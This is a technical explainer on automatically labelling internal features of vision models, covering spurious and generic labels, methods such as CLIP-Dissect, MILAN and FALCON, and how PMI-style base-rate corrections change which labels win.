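# Filtering spurious concept labels when explaining features of vision models

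## What is a feature label, and when is it spurious?

A feature label is a word or short phrase that names what one internal quantity of a neural network responds to. A vision model can contain tens of thousands of these quantities, too many for people to study by hand, so researchers have built methods to label them automatically. Most of these methods gather the images on which a quantity is highest and look for words that describe those images.

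A label can be wrong about a feature even when it accurately describes the images that activate it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to cartons. Cats often sit in cartons, so many of the images that most strongly activate the feature also contain cats, and a method that uses only those images may label the feature "cat". That label would be wrong, because the feature would respond to an empty carton but not to a cat on a sofa.

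### Features, activations and images

A feature is any internal quantity of a model that gives one number per image, called its activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" instead of "feature" and allows any scalar function of the network's input. A single neuron qualifies. A channel of a convolutional network produces a value at every position in the image, so it qualifies once those values are averaged into one number.

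Many recent labelling papers study the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the vision model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector z in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder tries to recover h as Wz + b. Each entry of z is a feature. Bouanani and colleagues trained SAEs with 30,000 units, of which only 64 could be active at a time. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Activation to Intervention* that a dense representation makes it hard to pick out the evidence behind a prediction, while an SAE splits the representation into separate pieces. The SAE does not name these pieces, so someone has to label them.

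To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run a collection of images, called the probing dataset, through the model and record the feature's activation for each image. A common choice is the ImageNet-1K validation set, which has 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes. The images with the highest activations are called the highly activating images. In their main experiments, Bouanani and colleagues used the top 30 for each feature, which is less than 0.1% of the dataset.

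Many current methods then use CLIP to connect images to words. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both map into the same vector space. As *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the matching image-text pairs in each batch and lowers it for the mismatched ones. The trained model can then measure how well a word fits an image by encoding both and comparing the vectors. This comparison uses only the image and the word, so a high similarity to "cat" means that the image probably shows a cat, even if something else in it raised the feature's activation.

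### What a label claims

To label a feature "carton" is to claim that images with cartons activate it and that images without cartons do not. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, wrote down a strict version of this claim for neurons in language models. If E is the explanation, ⟦E⟧ the set of inputs that fit it and a(q) the neuron's activation on input q, then the claim is that

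a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧

for every q in the test set. One of their examples is the explanation "years between 2000 and 2003". It predicts too much if the text "2001" leaves the neuron inactive, and too little if the text "pizza" activates it.

Oikarinen and colleagues prefer a graded version, in which a label should approximate the whole function from input to activation. That probably suits vision features better, since a feature may be weakly active on thousands of images and someone has to choose the threshold for calling it active. The strict version is easier to reason with and is good enough for categorizing errors. A label's faithfulness is how well it predicts which images activate the feature and which do not.

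A label can be wrong by covering inputs that don't activate the feature or by missing inputs that do. Huang and colleagues tested 300 explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, all from the small group that GPT-4's own scoring rated highest. On average, only 64% of the texts that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and the explanations covered only half of the texts that did activate it. A high score from the labelling system therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate label, though the exact figures may not carry over to vision models.

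### Four kinds of error

Some candidate concepts describe no visual content. Image captions often contain words like "photo", "picture" and "background", so a method that takes its candidates from captions will include them. FALCON, a caption-based method introduced in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023), discards such words using a fixed list. This works because the words are uninformative for nearly every feature.

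Whether a label is too broad depends on the feature, so a fixed list of words cannot catch every label that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a probing dataset of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A feature activates only on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". "Animal" is a generic label here because it fits all six images, including the three that do not activate the feature. "Animal" would be correct for a feature that separated animals from furniture.

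FALCON's main example is similar. The feature responds to komondors, a breed of white dog with a corded coat, and the two highest-scoring words from the captions were "white" and "dog". Both are accurate, but Kalibhat and colleagues dropped them because the words also described contrast images, which resemble the highly activating images but activate the feature weakly. That left "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

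A label can also be too narrow, as "dog" is for the pet feature, because it leaves out cats. Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a method's labels are too broad or too narrow. MILAN, a captioning system from 2022, learned from human descriptions of highly activating images. Oikarinen and Weng and Kalibhat and colleagues found its descriptions often too generic, while Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, say that it misses broad concepts and writes descriptions that are too specific. All three groups were presenting a competing method, and Oikarinen and Weng used their own judgement to mark their examples as good, generic or wrong. Settling the disagreement requires measuring breadth, using images that do not activate the feature as well as images that do.

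The remaining error is to name a co-occurring concept, one that often appears alongside the real trigger, such as "cat" for the carton feature. Bouanani and colleagues examined an SAE feature that several methods labelled "spider" or "garden spider". Almost all of its top images contain a spider, but the fifth-highest shows a web with no spider, and "spider web" turned out to be the better label. In a model for skin lesions, several methods labelled a feature "trichoscopic close-up", after the imaging technique. Contrast images taken with the same technique activated the feature only weakly, and Bouanani and colleagues judged that it responded to lengthwise streaks in a nail.

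By the standard of Huang and colleagues, "cat" is a bad label for a carton feature for the same reason that "animal" is too generic a label: it predicts activation on images where the feature is inactive. Suppose the probing dataset has 100 images with cartons, 60 of which also show a cat, and 1,000 images with cats altogether. A perfect carton feature activates on 100 images, and "cat" is true of 60 of them, which looks like decent support for the label. But "cat" is also true of 940 images on which the feature is inactive. It is too narrow as well, since it misses 40 of the carton images. Images that contain the concept but leave the feature inactive are evidence against both generic and co-occurring labels, so the same kind of evidence can be used to filter both.

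The argument depends on those 940 images being in the dataset. If every cat in it sat in a carton and every carton held a cat, counting could not separate the two words. Gu and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in datasets of closely related categories, such as bird species. Two SAE features can activate on nearly identical images, and in the same regions, even though one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. Cropping the image to the active region does not help when both properties occupy the same pixels.

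A feature might also need both the cat and the carton, which would make "carton" alone too broad a label. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then wrongly output "carton" when it uses images of cats outside cartons for comparison.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

A spurious label describes the images that highly activate a feature but not what makes the feature activate. This usage goes back at least to Kalibhat and colleagues, who call the words that FALCON removes "spurious concepts". Most machine-learning papers use "spurious" differently, and confusing the two meanings would defeat the purpose of filtering.

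In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, but arises by chance or because another variable drives both quantities. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, adapts this to classifiers by defining a spurious correlation as an association ⟨y, a⟩ between a class y and an attribute a that is non-predictive of y. Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed the literature in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found very few papers that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers tended instead to call a correlation spurious when it was irrelevant to the task, when it failed to generalise, when a human would not have used it, or when it could do harm.

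These papers all describe a fault in the model. Bell and Wang repeat the stock example of a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because people photograph cows on grass and camels in deserts. A model for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospitals had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in a slightly different position at each hospital. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports similar cues in ImageNet classifiers, including "hands" for the class king snake and "bride" for the class groom. For the harmful cues it documents, the paper includes images that contain the cue but no object of the class, and four classifiers still assign them to the class.

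If a feature in the X-ray model responds to the metal token, then "metal token" is a correct label for it, even though the token is a misleading cue. Someone auditing the model would want to see that label. The king snake case shows how the two meanings of "spurious" can be confused. Suppose a feature responds to hands, and most of its highly activating images show hands holding snakes. A method that works from those images might label the feature "king snake", when the correct label is "hands". The spurious label would be reassuring, because it makes the feature look like a sound snake detector. The habit of photographing snakes in people's hands would have caused both the classifier's use of a bad cue and the bad label that hides it.

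So a filter should remove "king snake" here and keep "hands". It can do that by testing whether the concept goes with the feature's activation. A filter that tests whether the concept makes sense for the task will do the reverse, which makes the model look better without making its labels more accurate. Even a correct label doesn't show that the model uses the concept. Huang and colleagues distinguish a concept that a neuron encodes from one that the model uses, and a feature may respond to hands without affecting the output much. Showing that the classifier relies on hands takes a further test, such as giving it pictures of hands without snakes.

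### From a fixed vocabulary to open naming

Automatic labelling of vision features began with Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They merged five existing image collections into one, called Broden, in which annotators had marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. They then treated each channel of a network as though it were an attempt to outline each concept. For channel k they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of all image positions, enlarged the activation map to the size of the image, and kept the region M above the threshold. The score for concept c compares M with the annotated region L:

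IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The sums run over the images in the dataset. IoU (intersection over union) equals 1 when the regions coincide in every image. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded a lenient threshold of 0.04, and they labeled the channel with its highest-scoring concept.

When they merged the vocabularies, they manually excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They also asked crowdworkers to check the labels. Among the channels that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one network, the crowdworkers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by humans. But they saw only highly activating patches, so they could have accepted a label that was too broad.

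The more obvious limit was the vocabulary. Bau and colleagues say that a channel that matches a concept missing from Broden will score badly, however clear the concept is to a human. The method assumes a comprehensive set of labelled concepts, which the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) points out is a strong assumption. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) expanded the vocabulary by combining Broden's concepts with logical operators. In the same year, a new version of Network Dissection replaced the human annotations with the output of a segmentation model, but both methods still used a fixed list of concepts.

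MILAN generated free text instead of choosing from the list, but it had to learn from descriptions collected from people. CLIP removed the need for those descriptions. With it, Oikarinen and Weng could use any unlabelled images and any list of words, and for most experiments they used the 20,000 most common English words. FALCON draws its words from the captions of LAION-400M, a very large set of web images. In *Sparse CLIP* (2026) the features respond to text as well as images, so a feature can take its name from whichever of 98,619 words activate it most. LINE starts from ImageNet class names and has a language model propose new concepts, which it tests on generated images. In one run, a feature first labelled "pool table" responded more strongly to "weightlifting".

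A method that captions only the highly activating images can choose from far more words than Network Dissection, including many more generic and co-occurring ones, but it has much less evidence for rejecting them. Broden's annotations also recorded where a concept was present while the channel was inactive. Each such region enlarged the union and lowered the score, so Network Dissection penalized broad labels. Captions of only the highly activating images provide no record of these regions.

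## Where do candidate names come from, and how are they scored?

A filter can only remove candidate names, so the source of the candidates limits how good the final label can be. Suppose that the captions for the carton feature's images all mention a cat and none mentions a carton. Rejecting "cat" then leaves the feature with no label or with another wrong one. Researchers have drawn candidates from fixed lists of words, captioning models trained on descriptions of features, general-purpose captioning and language models, and captions that people wrote for other images.

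### Fixed word lists

CLIP-Dissect, introduced by Oikarinen and Weng, scores every word on a list for every feature. It first computes the CLIP similarity between each probing image and each word, which gives each word a column of numbers, one per image. Each feature also has a column, containing its activations on the same images. The feature's label is the word whose column best matches its own.

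Oikarinen and Weng tested four ways of measuring the match on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct labels are the class names. Cosine similarity picked the right name out of the 1,000 for about 10% of the neurons, averaged over four probing datasets. They suspect it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. Their best measure, SoftWPMI, picked the right name for 77%. It uses only the 100 images with the highest activations and subtracts a penalty for words that fit the images of many neurons.

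The contents of the list matter too. On the same output neurons, Oikarinen and Weng measured how close each label was in meaning to the class name, on a scale where 1 means identical. Labels from lists of 3,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words averaged 0.42, 0.47 and 0.53, while labels from the list of class names averaged 0.97. The 0.97 overstates the benefit of including the right names, because that list also contains fewer wrong words to pick. The other three scores are better evidence, because the labels improved even though each longer list added thousands of wrong words.

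A fixed list has the advantage of not depending on what the probing images show. Oikarinen and Weng probed the classifier with CIFAR-100, a set of small images with no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. A method that captions the highly activating images could hardly do this, because it would not caption a picture of a dolphin "little blue heron".

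The method can only propose words on its list. If the list holds only single words, it cannot propose a relation between things. Oikarinen and Weng tried pairs of words, but to save computation they paired only the 100 best single words for each neuron, so they would miss a good pair made of two words that score poorly on their own. *Sparse CLIP* has the same limit, with a much longer list. It compared the words that most activated each feature with the top images from a sample of 80,000, and found that the two agreed for most features.

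The method may not choose the right word even when it is on the list. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early neuron "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes, and another "underwater" when it was probably detecting blue.

### Captioners trained on descriptions of features

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces MILAN, which produces phrases instead of single words. One example in the paper is a neuron that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone. "Grass" is too broad for this neuron and "animal" is wrong, so a list of single words would contain no suitable label.

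MILAN trains a captioner on descriptions written by people. Crowdworkers saw the 15 images that most activated each of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models, with the active regions highlighted. Three workers per neuron each wrote a sentence about what the regions had in common, which produced 60,000 descriptions. For a new neuron, the captioner generates 50 candidate descriptions by beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps the most probable ones at each step. MILAN then reranks the candidates, with a modest penalty for descriptions that people would give to almost any neuron.

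MILAN's descriptions can be very specific, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", but they are limited to what its captioner has learned to generate. The crowdworkers used about 4,600 different words, while the captioner used about 1,000 on neurons held out from its training. Its descriptions were also shorter, averaging 2.7 words against the crowdworkers' 4.5. When the images showed something unfamiliar, the captioner sometimes gave a wrong name, such as "noodle dishes" for brass instruments, and sometimes a vague one, such as "similar color patterns" for a neuron that people described as "sea life".

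The captioner can also learn mistakes from the human descriptions it is trained on. Oikarinen and Weng point out that the annotators, like CLIP-Dissect, wrote "underwater" for the neuron that was probably detecting blue. The annotators saw only regions that activated the neuron, so they couldn't tell that a blue wall would also activate it.

*CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such labels, criticizes MILAN because collecting new descriptions for every new kind of image is expensive. Training a different captioner on the same descriptions makes little difference. In *DeViL* (2023), two other captioners scored 0.381 and 0.382 for agreement with the human descriptions, against 0.362 for MILAN. Even this small gain may not mean much. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) compared labels with the same human descriptions and found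 that giving every neuron the label "depictions" scored higher than every real method.

### General captioning and language models

Describe-and-Dissect, a method by Bai and colleagues, uses an existing captioning model, BLIP, instead of training one. BLIP captions the images that highly activate a neuron, along with crops of their most active regions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, then proposes five short phrases that summarise what most of the captions share. To choose among them, the method generates ten images for each phrase, runs them through the vision model and scores each phrase by how strongly its images activate the neuron and how closely they resemble the original ones.

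This removes the fixed vocabulary, but information can get lost at two points. BLIP's captions may omit the thing that activates the feature. If they include it, GPT-3.5 may still drop it, because its instructions are to delete unnecessary details and to summarise most of the captions, not necessarily all. GPT-3.5 is not given the images or the activations, so it has no basis for judging which details are unnecessary. If the captions of the carton images mostly say "a cat lying down", "carton" will not be among the five phrases, and the generated images can only be used to choose between five wrong ones.

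Crowdworkers saw the ten images that most activated a neuron in an ImageNet network and chose the best of four labels. They picked Describe-and-Dissect's label 51% of the time, CLIP-Dissect's 23%, and MILAN's and Network Dissection's 13% each. This is good evidence that Describe-and-Dissect's phrases describe those ten images well but, as in the test of Network Dissection's labels, the workers saw no images that left the neuron inactive.

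Bai and colleagues also tested the source of the candidates more directly. They replaced BLIP with CLIP and the list of 20,000 common words, so that each image received a single word instead of a caption, and kept the rest of the method the same. On output neurons, similarity to the class name fell only slightly, from 0.459 to 0.447. CLIP-Dissect had scored 0.53 with the same word list on the same kind of network. Bai and colleagues left CLIP-Dissect out of their comparison because they considered it unfair that its list could contain the class name or something close to it. That is reasonable when comparing methods, but someone who only wants the right label might prefer the list.

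Output neurons are the easiest to label from a word list, because most classes have a common name. Bai and colleagues found single words much more limiting in the middle layers, but they support this with selected examples rather than a measurement. Neither experiment included sparse autoencoder features, so neither result settles whether single words are adequate for them.

Later methods, including LINE and the one in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), have continued to rely on language models.

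### Retrieved captions: FALCON step by step

FALCON uses the captions of web images in LAION-400M to turn a feature's activations into a ranked list of words. One example is the komondor feature, which Kalibhat and colleagues found in SimCLR, a vision model trained without class labels.

FALCON first selects every image that activates a feature more than 16 standard deviations above the mean activation of the whole model. Kalibhat and colleagues then consider only features with more than 10 such images. In a larger version of SimCLR, 22% of the features qualified, compared with fewer than 1% in a network of the same design trained with class labels. The remaining features get no candidate names of their own, although FALCON can sometimes name a group of features that activate together.

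Next, FALCON crops each image to the region that contributed most to the activation. It finds this region with GradCAM, which uses the model's gradients to compute how much each part of the image contributed. This should keep words about the rest of the image from becoming candidates, unless the co-occurring object overlaps with the real trigger.

Cropping can also remove useful context. Bai and colleagues describe an early neuron for which the crops suggested only "blue" while the full images suggested "aquatic", and they treat "aquatic" as the better label. In a similar case, Oikarinen and Weng had judged "underwater" to be wrong and "blue" to be right. Both judgements may be correct, since they concern different neurons.

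FALCON then encodes each crop with CLIP and keeps the five captions whose encodings have the highest cosine similarity to the crop's. It needs to encode the captions only once, regardless of how many features it labels.

The method extracts nouns, noun phrases, verbs and adjectives from these captions. The noun phrases allow labels such as "hot air balloon", but the method does not keep the sentences that connect the extracted terms. A caption about grass near animals would yield "grass" and "animals" as separate candidates, without the relation between them that mattered for MILAN's example neuron.

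Web captions also contain many words that don't describe a feature. FALCON drops stop words (function words such as "the" and "of"), any word containing a digit or special character, and the words on a hand-made discard list, which includes "background". The list is easy to apply and usually harmless, but it rules out some correct labels. Oikarinen and Weng found an early neuron that activated on white backgrounds, which FALCON could label "white" but not "background".

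A hand-made list also catches only the words its makers thought of. In Describe-and-Dissect, by Bai and colleagues, the language model first labelled one neuron "Visual Elements". That label is as uninformative as "picture", but FALCON's list would not remove it. The method's image test replaced it with "colorful festive settings".

FALCON can only use words from the retrieved captions as labels. This is a problem for properties that people seldom write about, such as the density of a pattern, and for specialist images, where CLIP may retrieve poor captions. For chest X-rays, Kalibhat and colleagues suggest replacing CLIP with a medical equivalent and taking the vocabulary from radiology reports.

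### The Word Score

FALCON ranks the surviving words by their Word Score. Let T be the set of highly activating images and C(q, p) the CLIP similarity between image q and its caption p. For a word w,

Word Score(w) = (1/|T|) Σ max C(q, p)

where the sum runs over the images q in T, and the maximum runs over those of the image's five captions that contain w. If none of them contains w, the image contributes 0.

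A word's score is the share of images with the word in at least one caption, multiplied by the average best similarity on those images. In an invented example with 10 images, "dog" appears in the captions of all 10, with a best similarity of 0.30 each time, so its score is 1.0 × 0.30 = 0.30. "Komondor" appears for 6 of them, with a best similarity of 0.33 each time, so its score is 0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20. The captions with "komondor" fit their images better, but "dog" scores higher because it appears for more images.

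The published scores for the komondor feature have the same pattern. The share and the similarity can't be recovered separately from these scores, but no word's share of images can exceed 100%, so the captions containing "white" must have had an average best similarity of at least 0.37. The last column below shows what share of images each word would need if every word had exactly that similarity.

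| Word | Published Word Score | Share of images at a similarity of 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| white | 0.37 | 100% |
| dog | 0.30 | 81% |
| shaggy | 0.29 | 78% |
| coat | 0.26 | 70% |
| komondor | 0.20 | 54% |
| corded | 0.16 | 43% |

The real similarities will have varied, but probably not much, since every caption was among the five closest out of hundreds of millions. Most of the difference between the words therefore likely comes from how many images each one covered.

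The similarity in the formula is also computed for the whole caption, so if a caption reads "white komondor with a corded coat", then "white", "komondor", "corded" and "coat" all receive the same number from it. FALCON never uses CLIP to score how well "komondor" alone fits the image, which CLIP-Dissect would do. A word gets no extra credit for appearing in several captions of the same image, because the formula uses only the best one. A caption that says "puppy" adds nothing to the score of "dog".

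FALCON keeps words that score above 0.08. At a similarity of 0.30, a word must appear for about 27% of the images, or at least 3 out of 10. The threshold removes words that belong to only one or two odd images. It doesn't remove words that are too general, such as "white" and "dog", which have the highest scores. FALCON relies on a later comparison with contrast images to remove those.

### Retrieved or generated captions?

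Kalibhat and colleagues also tried FALCON with captions generated by BLIP-2 in place of the retrieved ones. For each of 91 features, they asked crowdworkers which of the two explanations better described the images. The workers preferred the explanation based on retrieved captions 58.12% of the time and the one based on BLIP-2 captions 41.8%.

The difference is modest. If each feature counted as one vote, the result would be about 53 to 38, and 91 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. The version of BLIP-2 used may also have been at a disadvantage because it had been tuned on COCO, a dataset whose captions, according to Hernandez and colleagues, cover only the scene-level details of a single image. Such a captioner might well write "a white dog" where someone on the web had written "komondor".

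Retrieval has practical advantages that the vote does not measure. It supplies several captions per image, each with a similarity score, and researchers can change the caption collection without retraining. Kalibhat and colleagues still consider BLIP-2 a practical alternative, and captioning models have improved much since the 2023 comparison.

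## Why do generic words score well, and does correcting for frequency fix it?

A method that ranks words by how often they describe the highly activating images favours general words. FALCON's Word Score, for example, ranked "dog" above "komondor" mostly because "dog" appeared for more of the images. A frequency score like this uses the share of highly activating images that show a concept to estimate P(concept | active), the probability that an image shows the concept given that it activates the feature. The calculation ignores images that leave the feature inactive, so a word's score does not drop when the word describes those images too.

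Broad concepts therefore have an advantage whatever the feature responds to. Every komondor is a dog and every dog is an animal, so any set of photographs contains at least as many animals as dogs, and at least as many dogs as komondors. Replacing a concept with a broader one can raise P(concept | active) but can't lower it. This is guaranteed only if every image is labeled with every concept it shows. A caption may say "komondor" without saying "dog", so the more specific word can score higher when the labels come from captions.

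### Recall and the pet feature

Oikarinen and colleagues use their example of a pet feature to compare three scores. The feature activates on two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Let a be a column of six numbers, with a 1 for each image that activates the feature and a 0 for each of the others. Let c be a similar column that marks the images showing the concept. The product a · c then counts the images that are marked in both columns, and

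recall = (a · c) / Σa

precision = (a · c) / Σc

IoU = (a · c) / (Σa + Σc − a · c)

Recall is the share of active images that show the concept, or P(concept | active). Precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the feature, or P(active | concept). IoU is the score from Network Dissection, computed here over whole images instead of regions.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
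|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score. The two labels differ only for the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, where c is 0 for "pet" and 1 for "animal". Since a is 0 for all three, a · c is the same for both labels, and so is recall. Precision has the opposite weakness, since it can't separate "pet" from the narrower labels "dog" and "cat". Only IoU scores the right label, "pet", above all the others.

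The terms "recall" and "precision" can be confusing here. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the feature will activate. The two terms swap if the feature is instead treated as a detector for the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues note that an influential 2015 paper on vision models used the terms in this second way.

The most common way to test labels with people also measures recall. Researchers show crowdworkers the highly activating images and ask whether the label describes them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that the share of images on which the workers agree is recall, so this test cannot penalize a label for being too broad. A labelling method that maximises recall will therefore do well on the test, but that result is little evidence about how well the label fits images that neither the method nor the test used.

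Telling raters to penalize generic labels can help only a little. When Oikarinen and Weng had two raters judge CLIP-Dissect's labels, the guidelines gave half marks to a label that was accurate but too generic. The raters saw only the ten most activating images for each neuron, so they could judge whether a label was too broad only by what those ten images had in common. If all ten showed dogs, "pet" would have looked too generic even for a feature that also responds to cats.

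Recall is attractive mainly because it requires checking fewer images. For a feature with 50 highly activating images in a dataset of 50,000, someone has to check only those 50 to compute recall, but all 50,000 to compute IoU exactly. Oikarinen and colleagues add that crowdworkers would probably give noisy answers on the full dataset, because nearly every image they saw would lack the concept.

### Correcting for the base rate

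A cheaper way to penalize generic words is to compare how often a word describes the active images with how often it describes images in general. The second number is the word's base rate. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between the two. With B for the set of highly activating images and t for a candidate label,

PMI(t; B) = log p(t | B) − log p(t)

A word that is as common among the active images as it is overall gets a PMI of 0, however often it describes the active images. In the pet example, "animal" describes all six images, so its PMI is log 1 = 0. "Pet" describes all the active images but only half of the six, so its PMI is log 2. PMI therefore corrects the high score of "animal", but "dog" and "cat" also score log 2, because each is twice as common among the active images as it is overall.

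Image captioning had a related problem before researchers applied PMI to features. In *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) found that captioning models favored common sentences even when they were wrong. They took the five most frequent captions in a training set, including one about a man with a tennis racquet on a tennis court, and paired them with images that lacked at least one of the objects mentioned. For 73% of the images, the model gave one of these wrong captions a higher probability than at least one of the captions people had written. This was a fairly easy threshold to meet, since each image had five human captions and a wrong caption had to outscore only one of them. Still, the result suggests that common wording can raise a caption's probability more than a mismatch with the image lowers it.

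Their remedy was to have the captioning model propose ten captions and then rerank them. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation had already used mutual information in this way. For an image I and a caption s, the new score is

log P(s | I) − λ log P(s)

where a language model trained on captions estimates P(s), and λ sets the strength of the correction. At λ = 0 there is no correction, and λ = 1 gives PMI. This is weighted PMI, or WPMI.

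Wang and colleagues also rewrote the score using Bayes' rule, and the result explains what λ does. Applied to a label and a set of active images, it is

log p(t | B) − λ log p(t) = (1 − λ) log p(t | B) + λ log p(B | t) − λ log p(B)

The last term is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest is a weighted average of log p(t | B) (log recall) and log p(B | t) (log precision). The score ranks labels by recall alone when λ = 0 and by precision alone when λ = 1. For any value in between, "pet" ranks first in the example because it is the only label with perfect recall and precision.

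PMI therefore replaces a bias towards broad labels with a bias towards narrow ones. A word's base rate is also evidence about inactive images, because subtracting the number of active images with the word from the total number with it gives the number of inactive images with it.

### How strong should the correction be?

Real labels are rarely perfect on both measures, so the choice of λ matters. Suppose a probing dataset has 50,000 captioned images and a feature is active on 50 of them, all photographs of komondors. All 50 captions mention a dog, 45 contain "photo" and 30 contain "komondor". One of the 50 also contains "Tuesday", which appears in no other caption in the dataset. The table gives invented rates for these words and the resulting scores, using natural logarithms.

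| Word | Rate among active images | Rate overall | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| photo | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| dog | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| komondor | 0.6 | 0.0006 | −0.51 | 0.97 | 3.94 | 6.91 |
| Tuesday | 0.02 | 0.00002 | −3.91 | −1.75 | 2.58 | 6.91 |

Without a correction, "dog" scores highest and even "photo" scores higher than "komondor". With a weak correction, at a λ of about 0.1, "komondor" overtakes "dog", and at λ = 0.6 it leads by a wide margin.

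At λ = 1, "komondor" ties with "Tuesday". Both words are 1,000 times as common among the active images as overall, which is the highest ratio possible when 50 images in 50,000 are active. Any word that appears only in the captions of active images reaches this maximum, whether it appears there 30 times or once. The score for "Tuesday" is also fragile, since one more caption with the word on an inactive image would lower it from 6.91 to 6.21. The same change would lower the score for "komondor" only to 6.87.

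A less obvious problem appears at λ = 0.6, where "Tuesday" already ranks second, ahead of "dog". If "komondor" were missing from the candidates, the feature's label would be "Tuesday". Someone studying the model would learn more from "dog", although its low rank is in one sense correct, because "dog" is true of 5,950 inactive images.

One safeguard is to shortlist candidates by recall before applying the correction. Wang and colleagues did this by reranking only the model's ten most probable captions. Requiring a minimum number of images per word, as FALCON's threshold implicitly does, would also remove "Tuesday".

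The best value of λ also varies between systems. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, for three captioning models combined with three ways of estimating P(s), and the best value ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. With the captioning model that gained most, their own measure of accurate and distinctive captions rose from 23.7 to 25.3, and a measure of how often captions mention absent objects fell from 8.7 to 7.8. The second result is more convincing, because they had designed the first measure to reward uncommon concepts. Some changes added no information, such as replacing "group" with "herd" for one picture of giraffes.

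The base rate also depends on the dataset. In the table, "dog" has a rate of 0.12 because 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, by Oikarinen and Weng's count. In a dataset of street scenes, perhaps only 100 of 50,000 images would show a dog. If the 50 komondors were among them, "dog" would score 1.24 and "komondor" 0.97 at λ = 0.2, so the same feature would get a different label.

### MILAN: a weak correction

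In its comparison of labelling methods, *CoSy* lists MILAN as maximising WPMI, CLIP-Dissect as maximising SoftWPMI, and FALCON as maximising an average CLIP score. FALCON's score therefore doesn't correct for the base rate.

MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, estimates the two probabilities with separate models. Its captioner gives p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the highly activating regions E as d. A small language model, trained only on the text of the crowdworkers' descriptions, gives p(d), the probability that a person would use d for an arbitrary neuron. The base rate therefore measures how often a description suits neurons rather than images.

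The full correction, with λ = 1, tended to produce broken English. Words such as "the" are common in descriptions of every neuron, so the penalty made the captioner less likely to use them. MILAN therefore uses λ = 0.2 and reranks only the captioner's 50 candidate descriptions. A description as unlikely as "Tuesday" would probably not be among them.

The paper also compares MILAN with its own captioner without the correction, which is a fairly clean test of whether the correction helps. It measures agreement with the human descriptions using BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. On four networks that the captioner had not seen in training, the correction raised the score from 0.34 to 0.38, from 0.31 to 0.37, from 0.27 to 0.35, and only from 0.30 to 0.31 on the last.

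These gains are limited evidence for two reasons. First, the human descriptions are an imprecise standard, since people describing the same neuron in these networks had an average agreement of only 0.17 to 0.27, also measured by BERTScore. Second, the annotators saw only active regions, so the gains show that the corrected descriptions are closer to what people write about those regions, but not that they are false of the inactive images.

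A weak correction (a small λ) also leaves some generic labels in place. Oikarinen and Weng show a neuron that responds to buses but that one version of MILAN labelled "vehicles". They propose a competing method, but this is the kind of error one would expect from a weak correction.

### CLIP-Dissect: WPMI and SoftWPMI

CLIP-Dissect uses the same formula but doesn't count words or train a captioner. Its probabilities come from CLIP. For each image x, it takes CLIP's similarity to every word on the list, multiplies the similarities by a constant, and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. The result for word t is p(t | x). The probability that t describes the whole set B is the product over its images:

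p(t | B) = Π p(t | x)

CLIP-Dissect gets the base rate p(t) by computing this product for each neuron's highly activating images and averaging over all neurons in the layer. A word that fits many neurons has a higher average, so it receives a larger penalty. For plain WPMI, Oikarinen and Weng used the top 28 images for each neuron and λ = 0.6.

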